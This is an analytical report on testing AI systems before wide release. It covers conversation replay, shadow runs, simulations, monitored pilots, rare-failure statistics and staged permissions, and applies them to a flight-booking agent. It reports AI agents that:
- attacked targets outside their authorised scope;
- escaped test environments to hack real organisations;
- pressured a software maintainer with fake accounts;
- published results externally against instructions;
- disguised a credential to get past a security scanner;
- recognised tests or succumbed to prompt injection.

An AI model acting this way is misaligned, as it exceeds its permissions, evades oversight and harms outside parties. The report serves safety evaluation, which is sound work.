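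The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. Another model graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and lying about using tools. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, while OpenAI's usual test, a collection of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, did so in 7.

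Replay did less well against the simple guess that nothing would change from the previous model. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were closer than the previous model's rates for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but they were not more accurate overall. Williams and colleagues explain that many rates had barely changed, which makes the simple guess hard to beat. Where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was closer in 8 of 11 cases. This advantage matters because developers most need to know about the larger changes, but replay doesn't show beforehand which rates will change.

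The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live product. They estimate that a perfect copy of the live product would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. If they are right, better engineering could fix much of the problem.

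Replay in this form measures a single answer, so it misses how the conversation might change as the user reacts to the new model. The study also excluded business customers, uploaded files and OpenAI's coding product. A more serious gap is that replay can miss rare harms. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 90% chance of containing no example ((1 − 10⁻⁷)^(10⁶) ≈ 0.90). Whether it is worth delaying a release to run a test depends partly on how likely the test is to catch a danger.

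Our company has no earlier agent, so it has no conversations of its own to replay, but it could start from public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and found an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent private data. That could be good enough to find common faults in a chatbot. But testing an agent that books flights also requires an airline website that responds to it, and old chats don't include one.

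Replaying an agent's work on live websites could cause the harm that the company is trying to forecast, so OpenAI's researchers had another model imitate the tools. It used records of earlier tool responses, a copy of the relevant code and read-only access to network services. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When a third model was shown a real and a simulated session and asked which was real, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the extra records and access, the figure was 11.6%. However, the researchers had tuned the simulator against this kind of judge, and a more capable model might still notice the difference.

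### Shadow runs on live inputs

In a shadow run, the system receives each new case as it arrives, at the same time as the people who handle it, and its output is stored where they cannot see it. Once the outcome of the case is known, the developer compares it with the stored output. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes an example from a London children's hospital, where a model predicted how long each heart patient would stay. Over six months, the software stored predictions for 1,052 admissions, hidden from the clinicians, for comparison with the actual stays.

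Medicine has used this method for years, usually under the name "silent trial". *The silent trial* (2022) reports one for a model that predicts whether a blockage is causing the swelling in an infant's kidney. The measure was the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen infant with a blockage than to one without. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The model had scored 0.90 during development, but it scored 0.50 on live patients in the silent trial.

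The researchers found that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was blocked, and that the format of the images had changed. After they corrected for this, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial data. No infant's treatment had depended on the faulty predictions. This is a strong argument for a shadow run, because the earlier score had looked excellent and nothing in the old data would have revealed the problem.

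The results of a shadow run can also support a formal decision. According to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, hospital staff in Britain's National Health Service used findings from a shadow run to choose the system's settings and prepare a safety case. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

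A shadow run cannot measure how people respond to the system, because they never see its output. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that a shadow run can test accuracy, speed and technical reliability on incoming cases, but cannot directly establish that pathologists would work faster. It also cannot show whether they would trust the system too much.

Shadow runs also suit systems that make one prediction per case much better than agents that take a hundred steps. A shadow copy of our booking agent could watch an employee book a flight and record which button it would have pressed. But if that button differed from the employee's, nobody would know what page it would have led to, and the comparison would end there.

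### GPT-6 Astra's attacks on out-of-scope targets

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, published in September 2026, describes a test run before the model's release. AISI gave Astra hacking exercises like those in which other models had recently attacked real organisations. Language models simulated the whole environment, so none of Astra's actions reached a real system. AISI also switched off the filters that normally block hacking to see what the model would attempt without them.

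In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (corrupting software that others rely on) against targets outside the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, though Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that GPT-5.5 took a smaller set of tests. AISI then rewrote the instructions to specify that only the listed, local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets.

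Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person who answered "no" might have stopped some of these attacks, but in ordinary use many agents work for hours with nobody there to answer.

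It would be a mistake to read 29.2% as the share of customers' tasks in which Astra would attack someone. A rough estimate for real use needs three numbers:

chance of an attack per task = (share of tasks that resemble the test) × (chance of an attack in such a task) × (chance that the safeguards fail to stop it)

AISI measured only the middle one. Suppose, for illustration, that one task in 100,000 resembles the test and the safeguards miss one attack in ten. A service that handles 10 million tasks a day would then have about three attacks a day. If such tasks were a hundred times rarer, it would have about one a month.

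Even the middle number is uncertain, because the model may have noticed that it was in a simulation. AISI named this simulation awareness as the main limitation. The model might have attacked more freely because nothing was at stake, or behaved better because it expected to be watched. AISI concluded only that it is "possible the model could attempt this unsanctioned behaviour" outside a simulation.

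The comparison between models may be no more reliable than the rate itself, since OpenAI's own simulations put the two models in the opposite order. Astra had already done far better than Sol in the company's test based on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks for Astra's system card and judged Astra better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol in that replay.

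These results can all be correct, since the tasks differed and a model may improve on one kind while getting worse on another. But a developer that had run only its own tests would have concluded that the new model was safer. AISI's result does not provide an accident rate, but it gives a developer good reason to test the safeguards separately and not rely on Astra's restraint alone.

### Models that recognise a test

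Many researchers doubt simulation because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, it will pass the test and misbehave in use. The model may have learned in training that certain kinds of question call for careful answers, which can cause this behavior without any secret plan.

The best-known early evidence came from Apollo Research and OpenAI in September 2025. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, which cut the rate of covert actions in their tests from 13% to 0.4%. They also found that models often mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested, and that this awareness made covert actions less frequent, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from the model recognising the tests.

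Williams and colleagues later measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2. They showed complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test. They also searched the original model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested for safety and for "metagaming", which means reasoning about how someone would oversee or score the model.

| Setting | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions a safety test | Metagaming |
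|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly working against the developer) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (earning a good score without doing the task) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |

The model could recognise almost every conventional test when asked, often from obvious features such as exam-style questions. Replayed conversations looked about as natural to it as real ones. For chatbots, this is a strong answer to the objection, because a developer can avoid most of the clues by using real conversations.

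The answer is weaker for newer models and for agents. Two of the three measures depend on a model's written reasoning, and Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what appears in that reasoning. A low rate of remarks about tests might then mean only that the model leaves them out. An agent can also investigate its surroundings. In April 2026 AISI described how an agent it ran in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) worked out the institute's name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed some of AISI's research activities.

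Developers also have to worry that a model will mistake the real world for a test. This happened in 2026, after simulations turned out not to be sealed off from it.

### Simulations that were not sealed

Simulation keeps people from being exposed to a system only while the system stays inside it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from an internal hacking evaluation. METR investigated in August and found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had joined the attack. The evaluation itself seems to have given them a reason to attack, which was mainly to find out how it was scoring them.

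Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own hacking evaluations and found three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained access to a real organisation's systems (Help Net Security, *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests*, 2026). That is a low rate, about one in 47,000 runs, but a single failure of this kind can do harm. The contractor Irregular had misconfigured the test environment it supplied, so the models had internet access despite being told they had none.

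The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised this and carried on. Mythos 5 recognised it at first, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model concluded that the target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. The newest model behaved best, but one incident per model is weak evidence of a trend.

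OpenAI disclosed a similar escape from an environment that Irregular had set up. AISI also cites an August Reuters report, based on reporting by The Information, that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing.

AISI also had an incident in July, although its agents did not need to escape. OpenAI says AISI had deliberately given them live internet access so that they could download tools and work more like human attackers. AISI told them which simulated networks they could attack, but in 10 of 122 runs an agent still acted against real people or organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. AISI counted 19 such actions, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by Anthropic models, mostly Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add harmful code to a public software project and used fake accounts to pressure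 its maintainer, who refused.

One agent also left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. The runs were therefore not independent, although the usual statistics rely on independence, and one bad run could make the next more likely to go wrong.

The organisations involved have since tightened their testing. OpenAI added stricter isolation, encrypted its saved copies of Astra and began monitoring sessions in which the model uses tools. It now says that models with Astra's hacking abilities need safeguards during development as well as before deployment. Irregular told OpenAI that it had fixed the faults and added safeguards to its test environment. AISI (2026) improved its security, sandboxing and monitoring, and adopted the principle that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. Even so, in late September OpenAI paused training of its most capable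 models until it had further safeguards.

Defenders of simulation can fairly reply that these were mostly engineering mistakes, and that AISI's September test of Astra avoided the danger by simulating every action. But isolation makes a test less realistic. AISI had allowed internet access in July because a test without it would have revealed less about real attackers, and the fully simulated September test left more doubt about whether Astra was treating its surroundings as real. A developer testing dangerous abilities should probably accept the loss of realism, because some of these tests turn safeguards off and instruct the model to attack, which makes an escape more dangerous than ordinary use.

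Our company has an easier choice because it can run the copied airline website on machines with no internet connection. The travellers can be invented and the card numbers can be ones no bank would accept, so the agent has nothing real to damage if it misbehaves.

### Forecasts written beforehand

The most convincing evidence that a simulation predicts deployment would be a series of accurate forecasts. Before release, the developer would publish the rate it expects for each kind of misbehaviour and its method of counting. It would then apply the same method to real use and publish the comparison, including the forecasts that were wrong. The forecasts should also be more accurate than simply assuming that the rates will not change, or the simulation has added little.

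The replay of GPT-5.4 is a good first attempt. Williams and colleagues publicly registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They revised the forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. They later corrected two errors in their analysis, both of which had favoured their method. Across GPT-5.4 and the two models before it, forecast and real rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Replay can evidently distinguish common from rare misbehaviour in a chatbot, though it did not beat the simple guess overall.

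The evidence for agents is more limited. Replaying GPT-5.4's own coding sessions gave rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones, but this tests the simulator, not a forecast about a new model. There is no rate from real use to compare with AISI's 29.2%, and nobody would want to get one by deploying Astra without its safeguards.

Any such record is also biased, because a developer can check a forecast only if it releases the model. If the developer acts on forecasts of serious danger, those forecasts mostly go untested. A simulation could therefore have a good record on acceptable models and still be poor at detecting dangerous ones. Testers can partly correct for this by running the simulation on models with known faults and checking whether it detects them.

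Our company could begin with minor errors, which occur often enough to count. Before the first customer uses the agent, the company might write down that it expects between 5 and 20 wrongly completed forms per 1,000 bookings. If the actual rate for the first customers is 60 per 1,000, the company should also distrust the simulation's reassuring results about fraud and leaked passport numbers, which a small group of customers may never test.

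## Releasing it to a small group under observation

Our company can check its forecast of wrongly completed forms only by letting customers use the agent. A monitored pilot lets the company start with a few customers.

Supporters of pilots point out that real users do things test designers don't anticipate. A traveller might ask for "the same flight as last year", or paste in a long email from a relative and expect the agent to work out the dates. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, which announced a trial of a browser agent, argued that internal tests can't reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit or how malicious content appears in practice. Customers in a pilot also see the system's output and react to it, which doesn't happen in a shadow run.

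Releasing the system to a small group limits the harm while the company learns. If the agent mishandles one booking in 100, a pilot of 200 bookings will produce about two bad ones, and someone can telephone both customers. A public release with a million bookings in its first month would produce 10,000. But a pilot only limits harm this way if the company notices the bad bookings and is ready to act on them, so much of its value comes from decisions the company makes before the pilot starts.

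### Designing the pilot

*Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and civil society groups, advises developers to try frontier models in limited, experimental settings before considering full deployment. It also advises them to record each round, including what went wrong, and to define in advance when they will restrict a model to fewer uses, suspend it for repairs or retire it. Each company still has to decide who is responsible for these steps and set its own numerical limits.

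A company first has to choose whom to admit. Anthropic asked for trusted testers who were comfortable with an agent acting in their browser and whose work was not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. Choosing testers this way protects the people with the most to lose, but it also excludes the cases in which a failure would be worst. Our company might draw its fifty customers at random from the volunteers, leaving out only those for whom a missed flight would be a disaster, such as someone travelling for surgery.

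The company should record every page the agent saw, every action it took, and what the customer asked for and approved. It can't rely on complaints alone, because a traveller may never learn that the agent typed a passport number into the wrong site. The records also have to last. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a default of 30 days' data retention for safety monitoring of its most restricted models, which would be too short if a customer discovered the fraud two months later.

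Someone then has to read the records. Two employees could read 200 bookings in full. For a larger pilot, software could flag suspicious bookings, and employees could read those plus a random sample of the rest to estimate how much the software missed. The readers should not be people whose bonuses depend on the launch date, and they need the authority to stop the pilot without asking anyone whose bonus does.

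The stop rule should treat rare disasters and ordinary mistakes differently. One leaked passport number or one payment above the authorised amount could end the pilot. For wrongly completed forms, the company needs a threshold. It had forecast 5 to 20 per 1,000 bookings, so in a pilot of 1,000 bookings it might stop at the 31st such form. An agent with a true rate of 20 per 1,000 would reach that threshold only about 1% of the time, while an agent with a rate of 60 per 1,000 would almost certainly reach it.

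Finally, the company should set the pilot's number of bookings and end date in advance. Otherwise it may let a promising pilot gradually become a general release, or restart the count after each failure until it gets a run without one. An agent that fails on 0.3% of bookings has only a 5% chance of completing 1,000 without a failure. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one run without a failure rises to 40%. Starting again after a repair is reasonable, but the company should then report every attempt.

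Some governments already require part of this for their own systems. In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 35* requires government agencies to phase in AI systems, for example by giving some users the new version while others keep the old one. If an agency assigns users at random, it can also compare the two groups to tell the new system's mistakes from those people were already making.

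### Four pilots

AI developers ran at least four restricted trials of this kind between August 2025 and July 2026. They differed in size and purpose, and only the GPT-5.6 preview reportedly needed an outside body's approval from the start.

| Pilot | Size | Duration | What it tested or found | What followed | Outside gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's browser agent | 1,000 subscribers | August to November 2025 | Defences against hidden instructions | Wider release in two steps | None |
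| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations | From 7 April 2026; expanded on 2 June | More than 10,000 serious software flaws | About 150 more organisations; later versions still restricted | None at first; government suspended later models in June |
| GPT-5.6 | About 20 organisations | From 26 June 2026; expected to last a couple of weeks | Whether safeguards stop misuse without blocking normal work | General release planned for the following weeks | Yes: government reportedly approved each customer |
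| OpenAI's long-running model | Staff, number undisclosed | Undisclosed; account published 20 July 2026 | Failures that earlier tests had missed | Pause, new safeguards, limited internal use again | None |

Anthropic's browser agent comes closest to our company's product. It reads pages, clicks buttons and fills in forms, so an attacker can trick it into obeying instructions hidden in a website or email, a technique known as prompt injection. Before the pilot, Anthropic staged 123 attacks covering 29 scenarios. They succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one attack that worked before the safeguards were added, an email posing as a request from the user's employer led the agent to delete the user's messages.

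Anthropic measured the 11.2% rate in an experimental autonomous mode. By default, the agent's 1,000 users had to confirm purchases and other high-risk actions, and the agent could not open financial sites. Willison (2025), a software developer, called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate". He would have been right if Anthropic had released a fully autonomous agent to everyone.

In November 2025 Anthropic opened the agent to everyone on its Max subscription plan. By then, improved safeguards had cut the success rate of Anthropic's automated attacker against the best model to 1.4%, which the company said still carried "meaningful risk". Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* later announced a release on every paid plan. By then the newest models resisted every attack in the original test, so Anthropic replaced it with a harder one built on attacks by professional testers.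 These attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time against the same November model with that month's best safeguards. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but the 1.4% rate clearly depended on who was attacking.

It is hard to tell how much the pilot contributed. Anthropic names real-world monitoring as one source of the attacks it trains its models on, but all the success rates in these announcements come from staged attacks. Outsiders can't tell how many real attacks the first 1,000 users encountered.

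Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview for a different purpose. The model is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic wanted defenders to fix them before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations and promised a public report within 90 days.

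Anthropic published an update under the same title after 45 days. Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that the model or its users rated as serious. In a separate scan of open-source software, human reviewers checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated as serious and confirmed that rating for 62.4%. Fixing the flaws was harder than finding them. Maintainers of open-source projects had fixed 75 of the about 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic said it was still not releasing such models to the public because they could do severe harm in the wrong hands and no company had strong enough safeguards.

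The release may also have been less restricted than Anthropic intended. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) reports a claim that a handful of people from a private online forum got access on the day Anthropic announced the programme. According to Fortune (2026), one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly didn't use the model for hacking, and Anthropic said it was investigating. If the report is right, Anthropic did not know everyone who was using its model, and a pilot depends on knowing that. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 new organisations would each have to meet security requirements before getting access.

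Anthropic discussed Mythos Preview with American officials before the April release but did not mention needing their approval. In June, the government blocked two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but only after they were already in use. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had to switch both models off for every customer to comply.

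The government was involved in the release of GPT-5.6 before the first customer had access. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company began with a small group at the government's request and gave the government the participants' names. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) relays a stronger account, in which Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The Stack, citing Bloomberg, puts the number of partners at 20, and *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes around 20 organisations as government-approved.

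Even on the stronger account, the government approved the customers, which is different from judging the pilot's results. Altman reportedly said a general release would follow if everything went well, but OpenAI did not define "well" in its announcement. The company also objected to the arrangement becoming normal, saying it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer networks.

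Of the four, OpenAI's internal trial is the best evidence for pilots, because it found faults that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. It kept looking for ways around restrictions that usually made earlier models give up. In one case it was told to report its results only inside the company, but it got past the restrictions on outside access and posted the results on a public site. In another, it disguised a password-like credential to get it past a security scanner. OpenAI paused access to the model.

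OpenAI then turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task. The monitor can pause the model and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI replayed some situations where the model had misbehaved and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. It judged that what they missed was not severe. After restoring limited access, it saw no serious circumvention for several weeks.

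These results are encouraging, but OpenAI tested the safeguards on the kind of incident that had inspired them, and the user who decides whether to continue is usually the person who most wants the task finished. The good record also applied only to the trial. In the same month, agents in one of OpenAI's hacking evaluations broke into Hugging Face, so we evidently can't infer much about the rest of a company from close monitoring in one part of it.

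### What a clean pilot proves

If a pilot completes *n* independent tasks without a serious failure, the 95% upper bound on the serious failure rate is about 3/*n*. This is the same calculation as for our company's 2,000 replayed bookings.

| Clean tasks | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures the bound still allows in a billion tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 1,500,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
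| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1,000 |

A clean pilot of 100,000 tasks is far larger than our company could afford, and it is still consistent with up to 30,000 failures in a billion tasks. The true number may be zero, but the pilot can't distinguish that from 30,000. If the pilot had one failure, the bound would rise to about 4.7/*n*.

The bound is useful for common faults. After 2,000 clean bookings, our company can be fairly confident that the agent buys the wrong ticket less than one time in 100. The bound is nearly useless for rare disasters, because fifty customers who each book four flights a month would need 1,250 years to complete 3 million bookings. Engineers of self-driving cars ran into this problem years ago, and *CUBICS* (2026) calls it impractical to show by mileage alone that catastrophic events are rare enough.

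The bound also depends on the tasks being independent. If the agent fails because of how a particular airline builds its website, 2,000 bookings with ten airlines are closer to ten trials than to 2,000. After ten clean trials, the agent could still fail on 26% of airlines' sites.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

One way to learn more from a small sample is to ask how close the system came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the fact that a language model can answer the same question differently each time. A question that got a safe answer in testing may still have a one-in-10,000 chance of getting a dangerous one. They call this chance the question's elicitation probability, and they found that the largest values in a sample grow predictably as the sample gets bigger. Their method has four steps:

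1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each question in the test.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(*s*) = *a*ψ + *b*, where *s* is the share of questions with at least that score.
4. Extend the line to *s* = 1/*n* to predict the riskiest of *n* questions.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 questions, the riskiest 1% have a *p* of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest 0.1% have a *p* of at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when the questions are ten times rarer. If the line continues, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold step, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The riskiest of 100,000 questions would then have a *p* of about 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%. The company might have seen no dangerous answers in its test, but it could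 expect public use to include a question that gets one about once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and the base models Anthropic had developed them from. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest of up to 90,000 requests would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases. It was too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler statistical method was too low in 72%. Fewer low forecasts are an improvement because a low forecast creates false confidence, but an error of a factor of ten is still large.

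The method has limits that matter for a pilot. With only ten scores, an unlucky sample can tilt the line. The researchers also assume that the test questions come from the same mix as those in public use, so the method can extend results to more users of the same kind, but not to new kinds of user. They tested it over increases of up to about a thousandfold, but going from 100,000 tasks to a billion is a ten-thousandfold increase.

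For a chatbot, a developer can often compute the probability of a specific dangerous answer directly from the model. An agent's failure may depend on a hundred steps, so our company would have to repeat each booking many times and count the failures. It could take the most worrying bookings from the pilot and run each one 10,000 times on the copied website. This still couldn't detect a failure rate much below one in 10,000.

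### Growing in proportion to the safe record

A company can also accept that the pilot proves little about a billion tasks and use it to justify only a slightly larger pilot. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini have formalised this idea for self-driving cars as "confidence bootstrapping". *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes each stage of deployment as depending on a cautious estimate of the chance of operating without failure for a limited future period. Early stages limit the risk, and safe operation allows more confident estimates for later stages.

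The estimates come from conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires engineers to specify how likely every possible failure rate is, which they can rarely justify. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains the conservative alternative, in which engineers state only what they can defend, such as "80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000". They then calculate with the least favourable probabilities that fit this statement.

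A simplified calculation shows why growth should be proportional. Suppose our company can defend only one claim, that there is a probability θ that the agent never commits a certain serious failure. If the agent does commit it, the rate *p* could be anything. After *n* clean tasks, the chance that the next *m* are also clean is

(θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ) / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ)

The cautious estimate is the lowest value this can take for any *p*. It turns out to depend only on the ratio of *m* to *n*. For θ = 80%:

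| Size of the next stage, relative to the clean record | Lowest chance that the next stage is clean |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 99.2% |
| Equal | 94.4% |
| 10 times | 85.0% |
| 10,000 times | 80.0% |

A company that jumps from 100,000 tasks to a billion is in the last row, where the clean pilot has added almost nothing to the 80% it started with. If each stage is only as large as all the tasks before it, the company keeps a 94.4% chance of a clean stage however far it has come. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 tasks will then probably appear when the service has handled thousands of tasks, rather than on a day when it handles millions. But growing this way is slow. A record of 200 clean bookings would have to double 23 times to pass a billion, which takes almost two years at one stage a month.

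The result depends heavily on θ, which the company chooses itself. With θ at 50%, the chance of a clean stage of equal size falls to 82.8%. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that high confidence beforehand can reduce the required testing to a feasible amount. This is also the method's main danger for a company without a reviewer, because an optimistic developer can use its own confidence to justify skipping tests. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* adds that earlier versions of the method covered only systems that had never failed, whereas AI systems do fail in operation. Our company could apply the method above to leaked passport numbers and count wrongly completed forms instead.

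When a developer updates the model, the clean record covers only the old version. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* mentions methods for carrying over some of the evidence if the developer can assume that the change was an improvement. Developers should be reluctant to assume this, because GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor at staying within its task.

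### Objections to pilots

Critics of pilots object that the users are unrepresentative. Anthropic turned away testers with sensitive work and advised the rest to avoid legal and medical sites, and the 20 customers who tried GPT-5.6 were not typical ChatGPT users. In the self-driving car example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 1,000 clean trials in one setting replace only about 120 in another. That ratio depends on the example's assumptions, but it suggests that a company should heavily discount results from a pilot with friendly users when it releases the system to a wider public. The company can partly answer the objection by admitting users at random and reporting results separately for each type of task. If nobody in the pilot booked for a child travelling alone, the company has no evidence about such bookings and shouldn't allow them yet.

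Attackers are harder to deal with because they respond to the release itself. Few criminals will build a fake airline website to fool the agents of fifty customers, but many might if there were a million. A pilot without incidents is therefore weak evidence about attacks after a wider release, and the 3/*n* rule doesn't apply to them, because the rate changes once someone has a reason to raise it. Developers reply that they can hire their own attackers. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards, and had human experts continue the search during the preview. This helps, but Anthropic's jump from 1.4% to 16.7% under stronger attacks shows that how much it helps depends on the skill of the people hired.

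Some harms also take longer to appear than any pilot lasts. A criminal may keep a stolen card number for months before using it. Users can change too, and a customer who checks every payment in the first week may approve them without reading by the tenth. The product can also change. By its general release, Anthropic's browser agent by default approved actions it judged safe, with a second program checking them, so the experience of early users who confirmed each risky step was only partly relevant. A company can follow its pilot customers for some months after the pilot ends and run a new pilot after a change like this. It can't wait for every slow harm, but it should say which ones it hasn't had time to observe.

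The people in a pilot have agreed to take part, but others whom the pilot affects have not. If a hidden instruction makes an agent forward its user's email, that exposes everyone who wrote to the user. Project Glasswing burdened the volunteers who maintain open-source software. Several told Anthropic that they were overloaded, and some asked it to slow down its reports so they had time to write fixes. A pilot is still better in this respect than a general release, which would affect far more bystanders without their consent, but that doesn't justify choosing a pilot over withholding the system. A fair pilot would at least count harm to outsiders under its stop rule, compensate them, and give them someone to contact. Our company could also ask the airlines before it sends the agent to their websites.

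### Open weights

All these replies depend on the company being able to end the pilot, which it can't do once it has published the model's weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month.

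A developer can still run a pilot before it publishes the weights. Casper and colleagues recommend increasing access gradually, for instance with a beta test or approval for individual users, while the model stays on the developer's servers. This would reveal ordinary faults, but it wouldn't test the main danger of an open release, that users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Even models designed to resist this have generally lost their safeguards after a few hundred steps of hostile retraining, and the researchers estimate that an attack of several thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

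The pilot should let participants retrain the model on the developer's servers, with few limits on the data they use, so the developer can see what they turn it into. A pilot that forbids harmful retraining would be safer but would not test the product the developer plans to publish.

Casper and colleagues also discuss technical arrangements between closed and open access. In a split deployment, the user runs part of the model and the developer keeps the rest, so neither can run it alone. This slows the model down, and nobody knows how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing part. With hardware locking, the model runs only on approved machines, which few users own. With homomorphic encryption, the user holds an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted, but current methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters, fewer than the 124 million in the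 smallest version of GPT-2.

None of these steps makes publishing the weights reversible, so the developer has to apply the stop rule before publication and needs much stronger evidence than it would for a service it can switch off. If the worst plausible harm is severe and the pilot can only bound its rate at 3/*n*, a developer who wants others to benefit from the model can keep offering it from its own servers without publishing the weights.

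## Widening what the system may do step by step

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can also expand the model's permissions in stages. Unlike a pilot, which limits who uses the system and for how long, staged permissions limit what the system can do, so they can apply to every customer from the first day and need no end date.

The argument for this approach is that an error does less harm when the system has less authority. Suppose our flight-booking agent picks the wrong date in 1% of bookings. If it can only fill in the form, a customer who checks the form loses a minute. If it can also pay, the same mistake may cost $400. A company that can't show that its agent is reliable enough to pay can still release it to fill in forms. Thousands of people save time, and every form adds evidence about whether the agent gets dates right. Withholding the agent would help nobody, and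 a pilot would help only a few people. The approach is especially attractive when there is no outside reviewer, because a company that has overrated its agent will find out from wrong forms before the agent has paid for wrong flights.

### What a developer can stage

Our company could widen at least seven permissions separately:

| Permission | Early setting | Later setting |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Fill in forms | Fill in forms, pay and cancel |
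| Data | Name and travel dates | Passport and saved cards |
| Network access | Three airlines' websites | Any website |
| Spending | Nothing | $500 per booking |
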